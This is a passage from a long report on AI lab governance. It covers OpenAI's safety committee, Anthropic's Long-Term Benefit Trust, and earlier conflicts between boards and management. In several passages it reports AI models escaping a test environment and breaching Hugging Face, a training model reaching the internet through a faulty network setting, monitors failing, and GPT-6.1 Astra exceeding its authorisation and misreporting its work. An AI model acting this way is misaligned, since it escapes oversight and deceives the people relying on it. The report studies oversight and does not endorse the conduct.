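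In the August 18 announcement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, OpenAI wrote, "we have determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". It said many Astra training and testing jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. The company restarted the largest run on August 28, two days after it published its report on the attack.

A pause like this should interest the committee both when it starts and when it ends. Stopping a training run is expensive but safe, and managers hardly need an outsider's permission to do it. Restarting one means deciding that the new controls are good enough, and in August OpenAI had no published standard for judging them. If the committee's approval right covers training, the restart was a clear occasion to use it. OpenAI's statements describe these decisions as the company's own, but they don't rule out that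 the committee reviewed them.

The third pause came in late September. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training had exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The company then paused other training and testing of its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

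The company has also replayed the record of the July attack through the new monitoring system. It says the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was OpenAI's own test on an incident it had already studied, so the result probably overstates the system's performance a little. Even so, the new monitoring makes a repeat of July less likely by informing employees sooner. This helps the committee only if those employees, or their managers, have a duty to tell it what they find.

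### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra?

Before Astra, the most contested release of the year was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched in February. It was the first model the company launched that it treated as "high" in cybersecurity, the level below critical. A watchdog group claimed that the release violated California's AI safety law, and OpenAI disputed the claim. Kolter testified three months after the launch, so he could have had this model in mind when he described the committee's requests for data, but his quoted words don't refer to it.

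OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later. At launch, OpenAI announced that a small set of organisations would get access first and that wider access would follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Under the restructuring agreements, the committee should have had to approve Astra's release, because releasing a critical model is clearly a safety and security decision. Either the members consented or the approval right doesn't work as the attorneys general described it. Kolter's account of a final review makes consent much more likely. If they did consent, Astra is the most consequential model the committee has let through, although the public can't see what conditions it set. The committee can require safeguards like the limits on access, but managers could have chosen those limits on their own.

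The members had at least one awkward question to ask, about how well Astra could be monitored. Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that Astra uses a new technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. The campaign treats this as a rumour. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story and refer to the "supposed" new designs, but they also write that monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models and that Korbak had worked on finding the cause. The monitors had failed to run during the July tests, and the next model's reasoning was going to be harder to read. OpenAI's research leaders say that the company invests heavily in monitorability and refer readers to Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

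Four committee members probably handled the launch, since Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, announced his arrival on September 9, six days after the release began. He wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He was encouraged, though, by how seriously the other committee members were taking the problem. He asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and the committee has very little record of that kind.

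OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, less than four weeks after it released the previous model. CBS News reported this as the company's choice, and OpenAI's November 18 post on managing risk also describes it that way. The model failed to stay within its authorisation and had problems with how it told users about the work it had done. CBS News quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks, an area where GPT-6.1 Astra had improved.

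CBS News doesn't mention the committee, but the members may still have influenced the decision. Kolter testified that the committee had often delayed a model just by asking for information before its final review. If that happened here, and the answers persuaded Jain's team that the model wasn't ready, the company would still have announced the decision as its own and believed that it was. Managers might also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, or they might have applied their own standard and told the members afterwards. The public statements are consistent with all three possibilities.

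### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the new agreements. He said they could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could have little to do with what actually happened. Ten months later he signed Not For Private Gain's review, whose findings are mixed.

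The campaign rates OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. It only presumes that the wider approval right is still in place. Largely because of the Hugging Face attack, it rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on the duty of OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, given the warnings in May, June and early July. It wants OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew about those warnings, when it knew, and what it did.

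A bad outcome doesn't prove that directors put money ahead of safety, because employees can misjudge a warning in good faith and never report it to their superiors. The responders who let the evaluation continue on June 27 may simply have been wrong. The campaign's better point is that the agreements were meant to give the public an overseer for these decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that overseer was involved.

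On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went further than the campaign by suing both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous "without proper oversight" in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack one of 80 known incidents and blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

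Bonta is suing the Foundation even though its committee is the safeguard he negotiated a year earlier. The complaint groups the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI", so the charge of missing the warning signs applies on its face to both. But he is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and does not need to prove that the committee broke its mandate.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. He says the full extent of its violations is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. This is worrying because he secured regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders as part of the restructuring, and if he can't tell how many incidents there were, he hasn't learned much from those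 meetings.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of similar breaches. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's agents found and used unknown flaws in the company's own test systems, whereas the other companies' cases began with misconfigured test environments. It also notes that OpenAI's staff had spotted the problem early and failed to fix it.

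Pusateri told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. These are real improvements, and the three dismissed researchers still count the investigation among their proudest achievements. But the company made all of these changes, and in the reply as the Associated Press reported it, Pusateri didn't address what the Foundation's committee did before or after the attack.

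### Real authority, or authority that nobody has tested?

Management's lack of pushback can support two different views of the committee. On the more favourable view, the delays went through smoothly because everyone at OpenAI accepts that the committee has the last word. Managers who expect a refusal will fix a model before they submit it, so a strong committee may rarely need to refuse anything. The committee's frequent requests for data fit this view well, since they show that its members look at the evidence and are willing to make the company wait.

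On the other view, the committee has met no resistance because it has never asked managers to give up anything they badly wanted. The two formal delays may have been short. They may also have concerned models that the engineers already thought needed more work, in which case OpenAI would have delayed them anyway. Three of the four members at the time also sat on OpenAI Group's board. They would have had a good sense of what the company could tolerate and may have adjusted their requests accordingly, perhaps without noticing.

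Two delays in about twenty months are too few to settle this, and conditions have changed since Kolter testified. At that time, OpenAI had not yet rated a model critical or filed its confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. A delay to Astra in September would have cost much more than a delay to most earlier models. Management's good behaviour when delays cost less is only weak evidence of how it would behave when a delay is expensive.

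GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI will accept a costly delay. The company publicly gave up a launch weeks after its rivals' leaders had begun to argue about slowing down, even though the model was better than its predecessors in some respects. But Jain's team agreed that the model wasn't good enough. The committee's power to halt a release that passes the company's own rules is meant for cases in which managers think a model is ready and the outside members don't. No such case has come to light.

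On balance, the testimony supports the view that the committee can slow a release when managers don't strongly object, and that it does so fairly often by asking questions. It is still unclear whether the committee would prevail over managers who were determined to launch. The public record contains no example of it stopping anything during training and testing, the stage at which the July attack happened.

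OpenAI could disclose more without revealing much about its models. It could publish the dates and lengths of the two delays, whether managers had already planned to launch when the committee stepped in, and when the members first heard about the agents' messages. Kolter gave the number in court in May after withholding it in November, which suggests that confidentiality doesn't rule out such disclosures.

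## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust stop?

The Trust has no direct power to stop a release. Anthropic has not disclosed any power for the trustees to veto a model or dismiss the chief executive, and they have no approval right like that of OpenAI's committee. But they can choose and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The board can halt a launch, so the trustees could halt one if the directors they chose agreed with them, or if they replaced the ones who didn't.

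### From one director to four

Anthropic created Class T stock in 2023, at the end of a funding round, and issued all of it to the Trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The company wanted a delay partly so that it could correct the Trust's design, which was experimental. It also believed that a young company works best with few people to consult, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

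By Anthropic's count, the Trust gained a board majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan to a board that had grown to seven seats. It lost the majority 38 days later, when Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned. Kingston, a business ethics professor who tracked the appointments on LessWrong, then counted three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. According to loops, Kreps probably had a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on October 7.

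The vacancy mattered because of a rule in the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. As loops reads it, the chief executive breaks ties on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei therefore had the deciding vote whenever the Trust's three directors disagreed with the other three. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, but they left it empty for over four months, which suggests they didn't expect a confrontation.

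Outsiders also had trouble working out who appointed which directors. Anthropic didn't mention the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment in February 2026. Kingston first credited him to the Trust, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as a Trust appointee instead. Later, loops found that common stockholders elected both Amodeis, which implies that the Trust chose Liddell. It is odd that anyone had to infer this, since the Trust is supposed to hold its directors to account.

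### The trustees and what they can find out

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee when Kingston counted again before the IPO. The other two trustees on Kingston's list were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

The Trust was designed for five trustees, and Kingston wondered whether investors had voted to shrink it. A simpler explanation would be that the trust agreement allows fewer. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai on a site for software developers, implies this by referring to "up to five" trustees.

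Kingston was more worried about the remaining trustees' expertise. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI less well. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But a trustee can take that danger seriously without being able to judge test results. Christiano, who could judge them, has left the Trust and now sits on OpenAI's committee.

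The trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors after consulting the company. Morley and his co-authors say the short terms are meant to make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also give the trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague who has become too close to management, or too troublesome. The Trust's share carries no claim on Anthropic's profits, so the Trust gains nothing financially if a launch goes ahead. The directors it elects don't automatically have the same protection. Anthropic observed in 2023 that companies often pay their directors in shares, which gives them a reason to care about the share price.

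Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a request for a model's safety tests on either ground. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and they would probably miss a problem that staff haven't recognised or reported.

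The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary release probably isn't a transfer, because Anthropic keeps the weights. The notice rule appears to cover someone else gaining control of the model or the company, so the trustees can't rely on it for notice of a launch.

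### What changed with the IPO?

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its IPO on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Trust still elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms, but the company now has five classes of stock.

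| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
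| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, the number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share adjusts to keep its weight at 50.1%, however many Class A shares exist. If Class A holders had 10 billion votes, for example, the Class F share would have slightly more than 10 billion.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Any four of them can therefore direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Amodei can't do so alone. If no majority agrees, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders.

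The founders, through Founder LLC, can decide the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which describes a draft of the prospectus, identifies these as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person whom the company had yet to name. In an ordinary election, the founders can't remove a director whom the Trust elected. They also can't outnumber the Trust's Class T directors by adding seats, because those directors make up a majority of the *authorised* seats, according to NDTV Profit. If the board grew to nine, the Trust would presumably elect five.

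Nasdaq lets a company skip some governance requirements if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies as such a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises CNBC's coverage. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use only one exemption, which lets people who aren't independent directors sit on its nominating and governance committee. Independent directors still make up all of the audit and compensation committees.

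If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition starts, after which the founders lose control and Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The Trust's share can continue after that, and Class A holders would elect the other directors. The Trust would probably be stronger then, because no single group would hold a majority of the general vote.

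### Does the Trust have a hidden veto?

Anthropic's public documents leave little room for the Trust to veto a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence comes from the directors they choose and the advice they give. In 2023, Anthropic similarly wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the Trust to work on longer-range issues, such as whether leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

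One report conflicts with this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The article appeared on October 22, four days before Anthropic published its registration statement.

Francis may have meant only that the Trust can block decisions through its directors. As loops understands the right to advance notice, the trustees hear about a plan and their directors can then vote it down. But neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public when Francis and loops wrote, so the Trust could have had its own right to refuse certain actions. If it does, that right probably covers major corporate changes like the ones that trigger notice. A right to refuse product launches would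 be very hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus.

As loops points out, the voting agreement might also bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, they would have less freedom to replace the board than the certificate suggests.

### How could the trustees stop a launch anyway?

Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic plans to release a model next month with safeguards they think are inadequate. The easiest steps are to ask for the test results, tell Amodei what worries them and urge the directors they chose to raise it with the board. Nobody has to take their advice, but the managers know that the trustees choose most of the board, so it carries more weight than an ordinary adviser's.

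If management refuses to delay a release, the trustees need the board, which can order a delay by majority vote. The Trust's four directors can pass that motion on their own only if they all agree. If one joins the three other directors in voting against it, the motion fails four to three. If one abstains, the result is a tie, and Amodei would have the deciding vote if Anthropic kept the September tie-break rule after the IPO.

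Directors also can't just vote as the Trust tells them. Delaware law requires each director to use their own judgment, and Anthropic's directors must weigh stockholders' returns alongside the public's interests, even on safety questions. Anthropic has no rule like OpenAI Group's that requires directors to consider only the mission on those questions. Directors could reasonably consider the cost of a delay, since the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A director could sincerely conclude that a modest risk doesn't justify a long delay.

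A director who votes for a delay has good legal protection. Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, a director of a public benefit corporation meets the duty to balance stockholders' interests with those of the public if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. Stockholders can still sue, and in a listed company they need only hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth between them, whichever is less. They would probably lose, but a cautious director might want a thorough briefing and a lawyer's opinion before voting, and both take time.

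The trustees' strongest power is to replace directors who disagree with them. Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law generally lets the holders of a class of stock remove the directors whom that class elected, without giving a reason. The Trust is the only holder of Class T, so it needs no other stockholder's vote. It ordinarily wouldn't need a stockholders' meeting either, because it could sign a written consent unless the certificate of incorporation forbids it.

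The trustees would first have to agree among themselves. The Trust's documents require them to consult the company on certain key matters, and if changes to the board are among these, management will hear about the plan early. The trustees would also need suitable replacements willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company during a dispute. Removing a director without a successor ready would be a mistake, because it would leave the other side with at least as many votes as the Trust.

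The new directors then have to hold a meeting unless every director agrees to the action in writing, so a single opponent can force one. Company bylaws normally say who can call a meeting, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. Under Delaware's default rule, directors holding a majority of the board's seats, four of the seven, must be present. The Trust's four directors could meet this requirement without the other three. If one of the Trust's four seats were empty, those three could prevent a valid vote by staying away.

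If the board voted for a delay, Amodei would have to carry it out. If he refused, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, although the Trust could not. He would probably remain a director, since stockholders fill that seat and the founders control their vote. The board would then need a new chief executive, and the remaining managers would have to cooperate. *How often do these bodies meet, and could they act within weeks?* covers how many days this route would take.

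The trustees could also be sued for ignoring the commercial half of the Trust's purpose. That purpose matches the company's, so they must help Anthropic combine profit with its mission and can't consider only safety. The trust agreement allows the company to enforce the Trust, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The public, which the Trust is meant to protect, has no such right under the agreement. A careful trustee would therefore write down why a delay served the whole purpose, and would avoid removing directors on a hunch.

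The Trust could stop a launch, but only if every step succeeds, and much of the process depends on people who don't answer to the trustees. Threatening to remove directors is probably more useful than removing them. Directors who know they could lose their seats may listen to a warning, and managers may prefer a short delay to a public fight over the board.

### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee could shorten this route. The Trust appointed both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, to the board. If they are the directors who follow model risks most closely, the trustees already have two informed directors whom they can question and, if necessary, replace.

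The committee has less formal authority than OpenAI's. It is a committee of Anthropic's own board, which grants its powers and can normally take them back. Nasdaq doesn't require companies to have a safety committee, so the directors also decide what this one does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments. Unless the committee's charter lets it overrule them, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to take a disagreement to the full board, where they have two of the seven votes.

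Neither of them has a background in AI research. Narasimhan, a doctor by training, knows a good deal from Novartis about deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. That experience may transfer to AI, because drug companies also make such decisions on incomplete evidence and under commercial pressure. He would still need someone else to tell him whether the tests of a model were any good.

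### Can stockholders overrule the Trust?

Critics often call the Trust powerless because a large enough majority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported on a scholarly paper that treats this as an important difference between Anthropic and OpenAI but still considers Anthropic's arrangement the better model.

Anthropic deliberately gave investors a way to override the trustees. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and said that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes but wanted a "failsafe" in case they misused their power or the design turned out badly. To keep investors from undoing the Trust too easily, Anthropic made the required majority rise with the Trust's power. It expected that by then it would have more experience and less need to make changes, and that the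 stakes would be higher.

Morley and his co-authors list three ways to amend the Trust. First, the trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the board could agree on one until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors. That route should now be closed, which at least prevents the trustees from agreeing with directors they appointed to give up the Trust's powers. Third, a supermajority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent.

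The size of that supermajority is hard to establish. The only specific figure comes from a machine-written entry on a wiki about long-term risks, which is weak evidence. It puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. It also mentions an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. If the figure is right, the threshold in the last year before the IPO was probably higher, because Anthropic had promised that it would rise.

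By September 2026 the override was no longer visible in the certificate. According to loops, the certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several classes. He presumed that the trust agreement still had a mechanism for dissolving the Trust, but nobody outside could check. This would fit Morley and colleagues' account that the trust agreement, the certificate and the other contracts had the same amendment rules only if the certificate had changed since then or referred to the other documents.

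The override appears to have survived the IPO in a new form. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees would use Class E, which has votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi, each employee's Class E vote depends almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. The old 75% figure is therefore now misleading about who holds this power.

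The change addresses one version of the criticism. Some people feared that Amazon and Google might combine with other investors to abolish the Trust, or that an activist investor might buy enough stock to abolish it and then replace the managers with people who cared only about profit. At the IPO price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of stock, roughly a tenth of a company worth about $1.1 trillion. Both now get Class N stock, which generally can't vote. An activist who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote.

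Another version of the criticism is now stronger, because the people best placed to overrule the Trust include the chief executive, the president and the other founders, whose launch the trustees might want to stop. The founders can't overrule the Trust alone, and employees who have given shares to charity may care more about Anthropic's mission than ordinary investors do. But employees might trust founders they work with every day over three to five trustees most of them have never met. The trustees could be overruled if they tried to replace the board over a model that most of the staff thought was safe.

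The Trust still has some power despite the override. To use the override, the founders would have to organise a vote against a safety body soon after telling public investors how much it mattered, and some employees would object loudly. A launch could be delayed while the vote took place. The override limits how long the trustees can resist a determined group of founders and employees, so the Trust is much more useful against outside investors or a chief executive who has lost the support of his colleagues.

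The employees' votes end when the founders' share ends. After that, the Trust's stock would have its own amendment rules, which Libnanews says are separate from those for the founders' share. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although Class A holders would still elect the minority of directors and decide general matters.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

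The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees a way to act without replacing anyone. The blog post that mentions "up to five" trustees reports that they can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. This could help a Trust with little technical expertise, because the reviewers can check claims that the trustees can't.

The trustees' right to approve risk reports that rely on the danger from other developers' systems comes closer to a veto. A company under competitive pressure would find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require outside consent for it. But the right covers only the report, so a refusal would delay a launch only if Anthropic had to finish the report first. Managers could also avoid the requirement by basing their case on the model's safeguards, if the evidence for those was good enough.

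The Trust has traditionally been consulted on changes to the policy itself. Under the October 2024 version, the board approved changes after consulting the trustees. Under a rule like that, the trustees could have argued against Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause development, but they couldn't have vetoed it. Their directors would have had votes on it, which is how the Trust usually turns an opinion into a decision.

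Managers can also stop work without the Trust. Anthropic's pauses in training and evaluation in July and August 2026 are the kind of operational decision that its registration statement leaves to management. So is its decision to offer Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected users. Anthropic also said in the draft prospectus that it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These choices show that its managers will give up some revenue for safety, but not whether the trustees could make them do so.

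The trustees would find it harder to get Anthropic to slow down on its own. Thezvi reads the registration statement as saying that the company will bring in embedded assessors by itself, but that broader limits on the pace of development need the whole industry. A trustee who favoured a unilateral pause would be asking the directors to depart from what the company had just told its new stockholders. The directors would be free to do so, since the company also warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

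## What happened when overseers and management disagreed?

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust has had a publicly known conflict with management, so the evidence comes from other cases. Microsoft tested a new OpenAI model on users without asking the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, announced an armed drone for schools weeks after its ethics board voted against a more limited version.

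### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) dated the board's processes to 2021 and said the board had to review models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release. Staff prepared files for the board on how they had tested the model and which risks they had found. In its own submission, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy" such models. The board had no say over training. Neither company mentioned members from outside the two firms, so the board looks like a check that each company placed on the other.

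GPT-4 was the first model that qualified for review. In 2022, Microsoft mixed results from an early version into Bing during a small test in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview with the New York Times (Roose, 2024) that he had been told Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

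Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this. He said in the article's original version, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After publication he said that "more research" had shown Kokotajlo to be right. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although it approved the test later. If his first answer was an honest mistake, Microsoft's spokesman couldn't easily find out what the company had run without approval.

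The board's right of approval failed in India because the release didn't, in practice, depend on its consent. OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft, so Microsoft's engineers could probably release an early GPT-4 to users without OpenAI's help. The engineers may also have thought that a small experiment wasn't a deployment. The later approval was a weak safeguard because refusing would have meant condemning something Microsoft had already done.

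Nobody has published the dates of the test, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before the board heard about it. There is no sign that the board delayed Microsoft. The public learned of the episode in June 2024, at least 17 months after the test began.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, brought the test up again in May 2026 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her speculative opinion, the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own xAI. A harmless breach is a poor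 reason to punish anyone, but it shows whether staff follow a rule when they expect no harm from breaking it.

### What were OpenAI's directors told?

OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them whether the company was using its safety processes. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on the board from 2021, later accused him of giving directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blog post on the company's history, includes her accusation among the complaints that came out after he was dismissed. TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the warning signs before his removal.

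Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a similar accusation under oath, testifying that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She was an executive, not a director, so her testimony isn't direct evidence of what the board heard, but it suggests that whether a model was reviewed could depend on Altman's word.

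Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofits, about this. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed the lawyers' account was true in giving his answer, and didn't vouch for it.

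### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole of OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Altman. According to TIME, Altman had helped design this structure, under which the directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed him. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur), Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist). They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

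Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, waiting to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been removed as CEO. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article by the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 about the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, reports that Altman asked whether he could do anything to help.

The directors made Murati interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board had been a significant factor in its decision to dismiss Altman, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so (The Verge, 2026). Murati had also told the directors that she didn't want the interim job unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal, which Toner thought Murati herself could have done. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". When Altman texted Murati during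 those days to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Within two days the directors had replaced Murati too. Meanwhile McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". Employees then signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman. *OpenAI 2024-2025* puts the number of signatories at 745 of 770 staff. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

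The staff's threat to leave was credible because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had publicly offered to hire all of them. Microsoft already had the weights of OpenAI's strongest models and supplied OpenAI's computing power. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have kept legal control over a company with hardly anyone in it, and the same people could have carried on similar work under a board with no safety mission. Employees also held shares in a business that investors had valued at more than $80 billion, and the venture capital firms that had funded OpenAI wanted Altman back.

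The directors agreed to Altman's return late on November 21, and it was public by November 22. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who fired Altman still on the board, and he now belongs to the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI formed the following year. Staff, investors and Microsoft had no votes on the board, but they could make the company worthless to the directors, so they got the decision reversed without going to court.

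### Two accounts of the dismissal

Toner said at the time that the issue was trust. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that Altman's dismissal wasn't about AI safety and that the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that she also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate him.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post, examines them one at a time. She said the board didn't know about the launch of ChatGPT in advance and didn't know that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her out. Fortune (2024) quoted her on why the four directors had waited so long. She said Altman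 had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and it took years before the directors concluded that they couldn't believe him.

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified in 2026 that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she took this as a sign that Altman wasn't motivated to help the directors oversee him. She also said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the directors hadn't received the information they needed to do their job. She now wants developers to disclose how they make decisions and to let in independent auditors.

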